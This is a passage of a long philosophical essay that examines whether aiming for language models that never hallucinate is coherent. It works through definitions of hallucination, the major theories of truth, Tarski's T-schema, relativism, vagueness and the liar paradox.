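# Is it coherent to aim for language models that never hallucinate?

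## What does it mean for a model never to hallucinate, and how could that aim be incoherent?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns which words tend to follow others. They then adjust it, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions and follow instructions. The trained model generates the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, adds it to that text and repeats. Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, describes this loop as mechanically simple. Nothing in the loop checks the text against the world, although many products now add a search engine or other tools that can help.

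Engineers say that a language model hallucinates when it makes a fluent statement of fact that is wrong or has no basis in anything the model had to go on. Eliminating hallucinations seems to mean building a model that never states a falsehood. According to one philosophical objection, this aim is incoherent because a model that never hallucinates would need to stay inside a fixed set of true sentences, and language has no such set.

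### Two senses of one word

A small test in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows a typical hallucination. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the strongest open models, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt told the model to give a day and month only if it knew, but over three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so all three dates were wrong, and their disagreement alone shows that at least two had to be. Three popular chatbots were asked about Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year, and two of them named Harvard or MIT as the university instead of Carnegie Mellon.

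Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, such as a wrong birthday that is a real date, or a wrong title that a machine learning thesis might well have. A model can't infer a person's birthday from other people's, so if its training text lacked the date, it can only guess. For each person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of an older sense of the word. In machine translation research around 2019, a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on automatic summarisation then applied the word to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, people increasingly used the word for false statements about the world. So "hallucination" can mean *false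 of the world* or *unsupported by the source*, and a statement can be one without being the other. A summary's claim is unsupported but true if it adds a correct date missing from the article, and false but supported if it repeats the article's mistake.

Hallucinations in the older sense can be divided into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) compares definitions using a program that has to put a few facts about a place into a sentence: it is a restaurant, the food is Italian, and the prices are low. If the program writes "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", it contradicts its input, and the hallucination is intrinsic by the definitions in a widely used 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. If it writes "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", the hallucination is extrinsic, because the input neither supports "veggie" nor rules it out.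 An extrinsic hallucination may be true, since the kitchen may serve no meat. An earlier scheme, by Dušek and Kasner, does not separate contradictions from unsupported additions. It counts both sentences as hallucinations because neither follows from the input, and it also records an omission in the Norwegian one, which leaves out the Italian food.

Kalai and colleagues define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. An unsupported but true addition therefore no longer counts as extrinsic.

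These definitions also leave open what to check an answer against. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who studies general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore tie every verdict to a stated reference world, meaning the document, database or body of facts that an evaluator checks the claims against.

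*Language Without Propositions* (2026) objects to the word "hallucination" itself because it suggests a perceiver who normally sees accurately and occasionally doesn't. The paper uses the word only because it is customary.

### Sentences, propositions and assertions

A sentence can express different propositions, and what is true or false is the proposition it expresses on a given occasion. For example, "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" can mean that Frank used the briefcase to hit the boy, or that he hit the boy who was holding it, and one of these may be true while the other is false. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, which discusses this example, holds that what a speaker has literally said depends on what the speaker intended to express. That answer is harder to apply to a program, which may have no intentions. *Language Without Propositions* attributes the difficulty to how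 models represent meaning, which is at the level of tokens, whereas truth belongs to sentences or propositions. The paper assumes that truth is correspondence to the facts, which is one of several theories of truth.

To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true. A novelist who writes that a briefcase was full of diamonds doesn't assert that it was, and neither does someone who asks what was in it. For the purpose of counting errors, a model asserts a proposition when it presents the proposition as fact, and abstains when it declines to give a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues don't count abstention as an error. Their examples of valid outputs include "I don't know Zdan's birthday" and a correct birthday for somebody else.

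### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. A model that never hallucinates asserts only truths.
2. "Asserts only truths" is well defined only if some mapping assigns to each sentence exactly one objective truth value.
3. There is no such mapping.
4. So the aim of a model that never hallucinates has no content.

The conclusion follows from the three premises. The argument is a reconstruction. No published work appears to state all four steps together, although several make claims close to premise 3.

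Premise 1 relies on the sense of "hallucinate" that concerns falsity. In the older sense, which concerns faithfulness to a source, the premise would be wrong, because a model could be faithful to a mistaken source and still assert falsehoods. The premise also concerns only what the model asserts. Van Deemter explains veracity in a text using the courtroom oath to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. The aim in premise 1 is *nothing but the truth*, and telling the whole truth is a different and much larger aim.

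A model that answers sixty of a hundred questions correctly and replies "I don't know" to the other forty has asserted only truths, but it has not answered everything truly. If *A* is the set of propositions the model asserts and *T* is the set of true propositions, the zero-error goal is *A* ⊆ *T*, meaning that everything the model asserts is true. A model can meet that condition with a small *A*, or an empty one. To answer everything truly, it would also need *A* to contain an answer to every question it is asked.

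Premise 2 packs several demands into the word "mapping":

- Every sentence must have a value, including questions, commands and sentences that no model would ever have reason to produce.
- The value must belong to the sentence itself, and not to the proposition that the sentence expresses in a context, so "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" already makes trouble.
- There must be exactly one value, true or false, with no borderline cases. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees Celsius, and it is not obvious that there is an answer.
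- The value must be objective, which is to say that it does not depend on who is judging.
- If the set of truths is to be fixed, the value must also stay the same over time, although "The prime minister is in Paris" is true on some days and false on others.

Any of these demands can fail while the others hold, and the formal literature on language models does not always include them all. Kalai and colleagues come close to doing so. They classify every plausible string as either valid or an error, but concede that this does not fit some cases. If a user asks about "phones" but means land lines, whether the response is an error depends on something outside both the prompt and the response.

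In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) model a person who prompts the system, reads the output and interprets it as a proposition about a space of possible worlds. They evaluate that proposition, rather than the text itself, as true or false. Liu and colleagues assign truth values to individual claims, relative to an input and a reference world, and allow a third value, "unknown".

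Premise 3 has the most support in print, and much of it comes from people who study how humans label data. Machine learning researchers use "ground truth" to mean the labels they treat as correct for training and testing a system. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, attack the idea that each example has one correct label, and write that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Their evidence is disagreement among annotators. Given a sentence about a contrast agent and a disease seen in patients who had received it, some annotators marked the relation as "cause" and others as "side effect", and most experts could not tell from the sentence which it expressed. But in the same research, nobody disagreed about a sentence on antibiotics and typhus. The annotators were also judging which relation a sentence expresses, which is not quite the same as judging whether the sentence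 is true.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of the view in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data annotation. They argue that ground truth is "not a discovered natural resource" but something people manufacture through choices about whom to ask, how to put the task and what to do with dissent. Many of their cases concern hate speech or the perceived safety of a street, where the annotator's own life plainly affects the label. They want datasets to record disagreement instead of removing it by majority vote. They do not address whether a chatbot could be free of falsehoods.

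Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) argue in *Truth machines* that truth is a social and epistemic matter that "inherently defies any single technical definition", and that chatbots such as ChatGPT blend incompatible standards of truth into one confident voice. But they also suggest ways to improve how future models evaluate truth, so they don't seem to consider the goal empty. Van Deemter raises a narrower doubt when he asks, about a political essay, "who is to say what is objectively true".

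Barenholtz reaches a claim close to premise 3 by a different argument. Language models learn to talk from only the relations among words, and Barenholtz infers that language in general does not work by mapping reality. An undated forum essay, *How Large Language Models Nuke our Naive Notions of Truth and Reality*, more bluntly calls belief in a truth "out there" incoherent, on the ground that "truth" and "out there" are themselves constructions of human minds. The essay still rejects the idea that "any truth is as good as another", and it does not discuss hallucination. To reach the conclusion in 4, both pieces would need a further step from a claim about how language gets its meaning to a claim about what a model can aim for.

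### Four different complaints

People who object to the goal of zero hallucinations may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean that the aim is *incoherent*. An aim is incoherent when no describable outcome would count as achieving it. For example, nobody can draw a round square, however skilled they are, because no drawing would count as one. This is the only one of the four complaints that the numbered argument supports.

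A typist who resolves never to make another typing error in a forty-year career has a clear aim but will almost certainly fail. Most of the technical literature that is pessimistic about hallucination treats eliminating it as unattainable in the same sense. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from proofs of inevitability that developers should try to reduce and manage hallucination rather than pursue its "complete elimination". *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes the milder position stated in its title. The proofs start from a ground-truth function, which assigns one correct output to each input, so they assume something much like the mapping that premise 3 denies.

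An aim can be clear but *unverifiable*. Parents who want their child never to lie know exactly what they want and may get it, but they can never confirm it because they are not there for most of what the child says. Similarly, a model could assert only truths for a year without anyone being able to confirm it. Van Deemter describes a practical case from a pilot study of computer-written advertisements, some of which contained lines like "This place has an amazing atmosphere". The input did not support the line, but the researchers encouraged annotators to accept it because its falsity would be hard to prove in court.

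Finally, the aim may be *not worth what it would sacrifice*. A model could make sure that it never hallucinates by never answering questions. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a chatbot asked about recent negotiations between two countries. One possible answer invents a trade agreement with a 15% cut in tariffs. Another professes uncertainty about every aspect of the talks, including the facts that the model has. The paper counts that second answer as a failure of truthfulness too, which is stricter than the rule of Kalai and colleagues that "I don't know" is never an error. Some hallucinations may also be worth having. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) disputes the prevailing view that they are simply harmful, and *Language Without Propositions* points to fiction and art, where factual accuracy is not the main goal.

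A goal can be out of reach without being incoherent. *The Wrong Word Is Doing the Damage*, a personal essay on the vocabulary of AI error, says that zero error is not "a coherent goal" for any system that may speak about uncertain matters. It argues that anyone who speaks on such matters will sometimes be wrong, because some questions have no known answer, credible sources conflict and facts go out of date. Those are reasons to think that a talkative system can't reach the goal. The essay even names a system that would reach it: "the zero-error system exists, and it is the silent one". If the goal were incoherent, like drawing a round square, no system could reach it.

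## Does calling a sentence false depend on a theory of truth?

Premise 3 of the objection denies that any mapping gives each sentence one objective truth value. Judging that claim seems to require an account of what truth is, and philosophers have never agreed on one. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) connect this disagreement to hallucination in *Beyond Accuracy*. Regulators and AI companies mostly measure accuracy, which often means agreement with a reference dataset. Li and colleagues distinguish this from truth, which they call "a contested and multi-dimensional construct" on which correspondence, coherence and consensus theorists hold different views.

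A dataset can be wrong, but that doesn't mean philosophers must settle their dispute about truth before anyone can call a sentence false. Whether they must depends on how much the rival theories differ in how they classify actual sentences. Three sentences are enough to find out: "Canberra is the capital of Australia", "liquorice is tasty" and "stealing is wrong".

### Three sentences, six theories

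On the *correspondence theory*, a sentence is true if it fits the facts. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true because Australian law makes Canberra the seat of government and the federal parliament sits there. If a model never asserted a falsehood, all its assertions would fit the facts. But the theory leaves open which facts exist, and whether the other two sentences are true depends on that. If there are moral facts, "stealing is wrong" can correspond to one. If there are none, the sentence is false, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie held of all such claims, or it expresses an attitude and is not truth-apt, meaning that it can be neither true nor false. "Liquorice is tasty" may just mean that the speaker likes liquorice, though this reading suits people better than chatbots.

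Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language, thought it was empty to say that true sentences fit the facts. Sandbothe (2003) explains in *Davidson and Rorty on Truth* that Davidson's considered objection to the correspondence theory was that it never supplies separate things for true sentences to correspond to. If they all correspond to one thing, the universe as a whole, then "corresponds to the universe" is only a longer way of saying "is true".

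*Coherence theorists* don't compare sentences with facts. They hold that a sentence is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, whose members are consistent and support one another. A model with no errors would keep every assertion in line with that system. But many consistent sets of beliefs are possible, as Davidson also pointed out, and they contradict one another. A careful novelist could invent an Australia governed from Sydney, with statutes and railway timetables to match. Coherence theorists usually answer that the system has to be the one people actually hold, or would hold after more experience, and in that system Australia is governed from Canberra. This answer matters for language models because their inventions often cohere very well, as a made-up dissertation title can with a made-up year.

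The early pragmatists tied truth to enquiry and action. For Charles Sanders Peirce, the truth is the opinion investigators would eventually agree on if they investigated long enough, so a model would have to avoid every claim that such investigation would overturn. William James called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", provided it was expedient in the long run. The belief about Canberra passes both tests, because further research won't overturn it and people who rely on it to find parliament succeed. Taste is harder for Peirce, since nobody expects research to make people agree about whether liquorice tastes good. Richard Rorty, a later American pragmatist, complained that the "ideal" end of enquiry is no clearer than "correspondence", and that agreement in science has been local and short-lived. Atkin's *Intellectual hope as convenient friction* examines a more modest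 reading of Peirce, in which eventual agreement is a hope that guides enquiry rather than a prediction.

*Deflationists* such as Paul Horwich and Hartry Field think it is a mistake to look for something that all true sentences share and that makes them true. On their view, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true because Canberra is the capital of Australia, and "snow is white" is true because snow is white. The word "true" is useful because it lets people generalise. Someone can say "the model asserts only truths" instead of reciting an endless list: if the model asserts that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then Canberra is the capital of Australia; if it asserts that snow is white, then snow is white; and so on.

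*Pluralists* hold that different properties make sentences true in different subjects. Crispin Wright suggested that truth in some areas may amount to superassertibility. A claim is superassertible if some justification for it would survive any amount of further scrutiny and information. Michael Lynch treats truth as a role that correspondence can fill in geography and a kind of coherence can fill in ethics. A pluralist developer would need a different test of error for each subject. Critics ask what kind of truth belongs to a mixed sentence such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia and stealing is wrong". Lynch answers that truth is the same role in both halves, though different properties fill it.

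The *relativist* John MacFarlane holds that the truth of some claims depends on who is assessing them. Suppose someone said "liquorice is tasty" at six and can't stand it at thirty. In MacFarlane's view, they should take the claim back rather than say it was true at the time, because they should assess it by their present taste. If a chatbot told a million users that liquorice is tasty, its claim would be true as assessed by some and false as assessed by others. On this theory, a model can be free of error for everyone only if it keeps to claims whose truth doesn't vary with the assessor.

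| Theory | "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | "Liquorice is tasty" | "Stealing is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | True | True if it reports the speaker's liking and the speaker likes it; otherwise doubtful | True if there are moral facts; if not, false or not truth-apt |
| Coherence | True in any system that includes ordinary public records | Depends on whose beliefs form the system | True in most people's systems |
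| Pragmatist (Peirce) | True | Probably not true, since enquiry wouldn't settle it | True if moral enquiry would converge on it |
| Pragmatist (James) | True | True for those whom the belief serves | True if living by it works out in the long run |
| Deflationary | True | True if and only if liquorice is tasty | True if and only if stealing is wrong |
| Pluralist | True, by correspondence | True by a weaker standard, if at all | True if the judgement would survive scrutiny |
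| Relativist | True for every assessor | True for assessors who like it | Varies only if relativism extends to morals |

Every theory counts the sentence about Canberra as true and would count "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as an error. The verdicts on taste and morals differ, but only partly because of the theories of truth. A correspondence theorist who believes in moral facts and a deflationist who thinks stealing is wrong give the same verdict on the third sentence. Two correspondence theorists can give opposite verdicts because they disagree about morality, and they would still disagree if neither had ever thought about truth.

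This already weakens the argument from premise 3. Suppose that "liquorice is tasty" has no objective truth value. Nothing follows about Canberra, or about birthdays and dissertation titles. A model can also avoid the trouble by saying that some people love liquorice and others hate it, which is true on all six theories. (Vague sentences and disputed moral and political questions need more care than this.)

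### The T-schema

The deflationist's remark about Canberra and snow follows a pattern that the logician Alfred Tarski made famous in the 1930s, now usually called the T-schema:

"S" is true if and only if S.

The left side uses quotation marks to refer to the sentence as a string of words, while the right side uses the sentence to say something about the world. The difference is easier to see with two languages. *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* gives the example "'Der Apfel ist rot' is true iff the apple is red", where "iff" abbreviates "if and only if". The left side names a German sentence, and the right side gives in English the condition under which it is true. Someone with such a line for every German sentence would have something very like a translation manual.

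Tarski required any acceptable definition of truth to yield every sentence of this form for the language in question. He worked with formal languages, partly because ordinary ones allow sentences such as "this sentence is false", for which the schema gives a contradiction. Apart from such cases, almost every party to the dispute can accept the schema, although correspondence theorists want to add an explanation of why its two sides go together and deflationists think there is nothing to add. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) relies on the schema because it is so widely acceptable. The paper's definition of a perfectly truthful system matches the zero-error goal and, according to a footnote, needs no assumption about truth beyond the schema.

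Deflationists can answer the objection that we need a theory of truth before we can call any sentence false. Suppose a chatbot says "Sydney is the capital of Australia". If "false" means that things are not as the sentence says, then by the schema the sentence is false if and only if Sydney is not the capital of Australia. The only premise that needs research is that Sydney is not the capital, which any atlas confirms, so the sentence is false.

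The strength of this reply depends on what the sceptic doubts. Someone who merely wonders which city is the capital can look it up. But the reply doesn't help someone who suspects, like Descartes, that all our beliefs about the world might be wrong. Given the schema, if I can't be sure that Canberra is the capital, I can't be sure that the sentence "Canberra is the capital" is true.

Davidson imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, who hears "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past and writes down that "Gavagai" is true if and only if there is a rabbit. To get started, the linguist has to assume that the speakers are mostly right about what is in front of them. Davidson concluded that any speaker we can interpret must have mostly true beliefs. Rorty replied on the sceptic's behalf that this shows only that the linguist has to assume the speakers agree with the linguist, and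 both might be wrong. According to Sandbothe, Davidson later more or less accepted Rorty's advice not to pretend to answer the sceptic when he was "really telling him to get lost".

The schema has more force against someone who says that no sentence is true. Suppose "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is not true. By the schema, Canberra is not the capital of Australia. The same goes for Sydney, Melbourne and everywhere else, so Australia has no capital. But then, by the schema, "Australia has no capital" is true, so at least one sentence is true. They can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the schema, for instance by holding that the sentence about Canberra is neither true nor false, so that its not being true doesn't imply that Canberra is not the capital. Borderline cases may justify that reply for some sentences, but it is hard to think of a reason to give it for this one.

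So the deflationist declines to answer how we know that we aren't all mistaken, but does answer the charge that "false" means nothing without a theory of truth. The reply also leaves open whether truth is objective, since a relativist can accept the schema too. We can make sense of the zero-error goal if we know what would count as an error, and anyone who understands the sentence about Sydney knows what would make it false.

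### If nobody can recognise truth

Rorty had a subtler reason for doing without truth, which doesn't require any doubts about Canberra. *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* (Rorty 1998, first published in 1995) begins from the pragmatist maxim that a difference with no effect on practice should have no place in philosophy. I can resolve a specific doubt about one of my beliefs only by looking for further reasons for and against it. "I cannot bypass justification and confine my attention to truth", Rorty writes. When I am deciding what to believe now, assessing whether a belief is true and assessing whether it is justified are the same activity.

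A person checking a chatbot's answers about capital cities might consult an atlas, then a government website in case the atlas is old, and write "correct" once no doubts remain. The checker does not then look past the sources at the truth itself. An instruction to mark only *true* answers as correct, and not just well-supported ones, would not change the procedure. Rorty concludes in his entry *Pragmatism* (1998) in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that there is no way to seek truth apart from seeking justification, and he reads Davidson as ruling out any separate norm of acquiring true beliefs.

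Davidson agreed that truth makes a poor goal. In "Truth Rehabilitated" he argued that we can neither see truth as a target nor recognise it once we have hit it, so there is no point in calling it a goal. But he always thought the concept indispensable. Davidson (1997), in *Centrality of Truth*, wanted to restore it to a key role in our understanding, and elsewhere he counted it among the concepts without which we would have no concepts at all.

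If Rorty and Davidson are right, a developer who aims for a model that asserts only truths could never tell that they had succeeded. This is a serious difficulty, but it makes the aim unverifiable rather than incoherent. Rorty himself allowed a "cautionary" use of "true", as in "your belief is perfectly justified, but perhaps not true", and told the French philosopher Pascal Engel that the concept of truth can't be identified with the concept of justification. If a justified belief can be untrue, then a model whose assertions are all justified differs from a model whose assertions are all true, even if no test available today can distinguish them. Davidson had once argued against correspondence theories because nobody can step outside their beliefs to compare them with the world. Sandbothe recounts that Davidson had withdrawn this argument by 1990 because it works only if truth has to be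 something we can find out.

Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, attacks the claim that truth is a bad goal, and does so with a theory of goals from management science. On this theory it is rational to set a goal if setting it makes success more likely:

P(S attains G | S sets herself G) > P(S attains G).

For goals that nobody expects to reach in full, getting closer counts as success. Olsson's example is Sweden's "vision zero", the goal that in the longer run no one should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. A goal can also be better or worse at guiding action, and it helps if people can tell when they have reached it. Justification is a better guide than truth, because an enquirer who aims for it knows what to do next. But Rorty's argument needs the stronger principle that if people couldn't tell which of two goals they had reached, the goal that gives clearer directions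 is always the more rational one.

Olsson rejects this principle by arguing against a similar one in Peirce, who held that enquiry aims only at settled belief because a firm belief satisfies us whether or not it is true. Suppose that a slightly unreliable meter is the only device for detecting a dangerous pollutant. One person aims to use the meter. Another aims to use it and find out correctly whether the air is clean. Afterwards, neither can tell whether the second aim has been met. But the second aim is more likely to inspire effort, so it isn't obviously less rational. Olsson thinks truth may likewise be worth keeping as the aim that motivates us, with justification as the target we work towards.

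How much truth inspires people is an empirical question, and Olsson offers little evidence on it. The meter example is stronger without this claim about psychology. If someone invents a better meter, a person who wanted to know about the air has a reason to switch, but a person who only wanted to use the old meter does not. Similarly, a team that wants its model to agree with a particular encyclopaedia and a team that wants its model to say nothing false might run identical tests this year, but their tests would differ once someone found a mistake in the encyclopaedia.

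Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, disputes Rorty's claim that a norm of truth makes no difference to behaviour. His "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003) distinguishes three norms that might govern assertion. A speaker breaks the norm of sincerity by saying something they don't believe, and the norm of justification by saying something without adequate grounds. Price argues for a third norm, truth, which a sincere and well-justified speaker can still break.

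To show what the third norm, truth, does, Price imagines a people called the Mo'ans, who have only the other two. They voice opinions only in the way we do when we say "my own opinion is that P". One Mo'an says that the seat of Australia's government is Melbourne, having read it in a book from 1925, when parliament did meet there. Another says Canberra, from a newer book. Both are sincere and have grounds, which is all the Mo'ans' norms require, so neither has any reason to object to the other or to compare books. In our own practice, which includes the norm of truth, the disagreement is a sign that at least one speaker is mistaken, and it puts pressure on both to find out who.

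Price (2026), in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, returns to the exchange that followed. Rorty had objected that there could be no Mo'ans, because no interpreter would take creatures' noises for assertions if the creatures never tried to correct one another. Price took this as a concession that the norm of truth makes an enormous difference to practice, since without it nobody would be asserting anything.

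Rorty could reply that speakers who correct one another are demanding justification *to each other*, and that this social demand is what the Mo'ans lack, with no further norm of truth needed. This explains much of what happens in an argument, but it fits less well when a whole community agrees. Olsson discusses Engel's example of a community in which everybody has been brainwashed, about whom we would say that their beliefs were justified but false. Olsson suspects that Rorty would accept this statement and reinterpret it, perhaps as a remark about what a better-informed audience would think. That reinterpretation would preserve nearly everything we use the word "false" to do.

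Even if Price is right that truth has a role in conversation, he may be wrong about what that role is. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) traces it to the way speakers acknowledge or refuse one another's authority, and concludes that this account does not support Price's case against deflationism. The difference hardly matters for the zero-error goal, since on either account people who call an assertion false are doing more than reporting their own opinion.

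Davidson's account of where the idea of a mistake comes from, which Price quotes at length, supports the same conclusion. Two animals have learned to react alike to some danger and to read each other's reactions. One day only one of them reacts, and the danger doesn't appear. It is now possible to think that the one that reacted was wrong. Davidson says that creatures that come to think this have grasped the concept of objective truth. He did not believe anyone could say exactly how they come to think it, but his sketch suggests that they acquire the notions of error and objective truth together, so nobody can give up the notion of objective truth and keep the notion of error unchanged.

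### Relativism, and whether its defenders can say "hallucinated"

Rejecting the correspondence theory does not make someone a relativist. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Davidson's view that it is belief in representations, and with it the correspondence theory, that "engenders thoughts of relativism". MacFarlane's relativism covers only certain subjects, so Premise 3 would need a much broader version to threaten answers about capitals and birthdays. *Global* relativism, the view that all truth is relative to a perspective such as a person's or a culture's, would be broad enough.

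Critics have said since Plato's *Theaetetus* that this view refutes itself. Steven Hales stated the argument carefully in 1997. On his definitions, a claim is relative if it is true in some perspectives and untrue in others, and absolute if it has the same status in all of them. If everything is relative, then the claim "everything is relative" is itself relative, so it is untrue in some perspective. In that perspective, something is absolute. But whatever is absolute has the same status in every perspective, so something is absolute in ours too, and the original claim is false.

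A relativist can reply that what is absolute in the other perspective need not be absolute in ours. Hales preferred to change the thesis from "everything is relative" to "whatever is true is true relative to some perspective". On this version, nothing is true apart from perspectives, but a truth can hold in all of them. The revised thesis can itself be true in every perspective, and it then applies to itself without contradiction.

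So global relativism can be consistent. But the repair that makes it consistent weakens it as an objection to the zero-error goal, because some claims can then hold in every perspective, and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" could be one of them. Davidson also argued against the idea that other people's truths might be wholly beyond our reach. We can make sense of calling a foreign sentence true only if we can translate it and say under what condition it is true, as with the red apple. If nobody could translate a set of sentences into our language, we would have no reason to call them truths.

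Someone who denies all objective truth can still criticize a model for hallucinating. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai. A relativist can say that the dates are false from the perspective of everyone who relies on birth records. A follower of Rorty can say that they are unjustified, and that nobody who had seen the records would accept them. The follower of Rorty will be more reluctant to object, though, when every available source repeats the same mistake.

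The older definition of hallucination, output that has no support in a source, doesn't help a person who rejects even these substitutes. "The article does not support that sentence" is also a claim that can be right or wrong, so somebody who thinks no claim is either can't use it to show that a model hallucinated.

The loss would have practical consequences. Geras (1995) argues in *Language, Truth and Justice* that if truth is wholly relative to particular discourses or practices, there is no injustice, because victims can no longer tell what really happened and "can only tell their story". Li and colleagues mention a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and read that he had murdered his children. He needs to be able to say that this is false, not just that it differs from his own account.

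Anyone who can say in any of these vocabularies that a model hallucinated on one occasion can also say that it never hallucinated. The second statement only denies every statement of the first kind, and it describes the zero-error goal. A relativist would have to add whose standards count, since a model might be free of errors by one community's standards and not by another's.

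## Is there one fixed mapping from sentences to truth values?

Premise 3 rules out a function *v*: *S* → {true, false}, where *S* is the set of all declarative sentences in a language. This function would have to cover every sentence and give each one a single value, regardless of the context in which someone uses the sentence or what anyone thinks.

No such function exists for English, so premise 3 is correct about a mapping this strong. The objection then depends on premise 2, which says that aiming to assert only truths requires the mapping. If the aim requires much less, the objection fails. How much less it requires depends on what goes wrong with the sentences that prevent such a mapping.

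### Context and changing words

Nobody can tell whether "I live in Oslo" is true without knowing who said it. Kalai and colleagues allow for context by sorting responses into valid ones and errors separately for each prompt. In one of their examples, "her mind" is a valid response to "She lost it and was completely out of..." but an error in response to "He lost it and was completely out of...". Many language models of the 1980s predicted each word from only the two words before it. Both prompts end in "out of", so such a model must treat them alike. If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

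A prompt may also leave out context that affects whether a reply is true. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones and means land lines. If the model replied, "Phones need charging every day or two," that would be true of mobile phones and false of land lines. Kalai and colleagues suggest extending their framework with "hidden context", which judges could use but the model would not receive. The reply has a truth value once we pair it with the full context, including what the user meant. The model may have no way to work out that value, so the error is hard to avoid, but it still makes sense to aim to avoid it. The model can also reply that *mobile* phones need charging every day or two, which is true whatever the user meant.

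Pluto seems to challenge the requirement that truth values not depend on what anyone thinks, because a vote appears to have made "Pluto is a planet" false. Textbooks called Pluto a planet from 1930 until August 2006, when the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition that requires a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto doesn't meet that definition because it shares its neighbourhood with many other icy bodies.

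The 2006 vote on the definition of "planet" changed the word's meaning and left Pluto as it was. People decide what a word means, but whether Pluto fits their definition then depends on Pluto and the bodies around it. If the context includes the date and the prevailing usage, "Pluto is a planet" can be true in a textbook from 1990 and false in one from 2010. One could argue instead that the sentence was always false, and that astronomers in 1990 were wrong about what planets are, as people once were about whales being fish. Some planetary scientists still reject the 2006 definition, so the context also has to include whose usage a speaker is following. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues set aside changes "depending on the era" before treating the acceptable answers to each question as fixed.

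So two of the four demands were badly put. Truth values belong to a sentence *in a context*, and they can be objective even though people choose their words. (On MacFarlane's view, matters of taste would need an assessor as well.)

### Heaps, kings and liars

It is hard to assign some sentences a truth value even when the context is complete. For example, a pile of ten thousand grains of sand is a heap. If taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap, as seems plausible, then 9,999 grains also make a heap, and so do 9,998, and so on down to a single grain. To avoid that conclusion, we have to reject at least one step, which means that for some number *n*, *n* grains make a heap and *n* − 1 don't.

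Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but that nobody can know what it is. On his view, "fifty grains make a heap" is either true or false, and vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Many philosophers find it incredible that our careless use of "heap" could have picked out an exact number. They think some sentences about heaps are borderline cases, neither true nor false.

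A second kind of gap arises when a sentence takes something false for granted. An example is "The present king of France is bald", since France has no king. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that the sentence is false because it asserts that there is exactly one king of France and that he is bald. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that a speaker who uses it *presupposes* a king, and that without one the question of truth doesn't arise. Chatbots often produce sentences like this. One wrongly credited Adam Kalai with a dissertation at Harvard. If it had gone on to say "Kalai's Harvard dissertation is about machine learning", Russell would have called the sentence false and Strawson would have called it neither true nor false.

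The liar paradox is harder to contain. Consider "This sentence is false". If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is false. If it is false, then things are not as it describes, so it is true. In the 1930s Tarski turned this puzzle into a theorem about formal languages. A language that can express elementary arithmetic can also talk about its own sentences, because we can give each sentence a code number. Write ⌜*L*⌝ for the code number of the sentence *L*. Now suppose the language had a predicate True that obeyed the T-schema for all of the language's own sentences. A standard construction yields a sentence *L* for which

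*L* ↔ ¬True(⌜*L*⌝),

where "↔" means "if and only if" and "¬" means "not". But the T-schema gives

True(⌜*L*⌝) ↔ *L*.

Together these imply that *L* is true if and only if it isn't, which is a contradiction. So no consistent language of this kind that uses ordinary logic can define truth for its own sentences.

On the usual view, every sentence of elementary arithmetic has exactly one truth value, and mathematicians can define the whole mapping from sentences to truth values in a stronger language such as set theory. Tarski's undefinability theorem shows only that nobody can define this mapping within arithmetic, so it doesn't prove that no such mapping exists. English is a harder case because it already contains the word "true", which we apply to English sentences, and there is no obvious stronger language in which to define the mapping.

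### If nothing settles what words refer to

The truth of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" depends partly on what "Canberra" refers to. The American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that nothing fully settles what words refer to. Only some of their arguments imply that the truth values of whole sentences are unsettled too.

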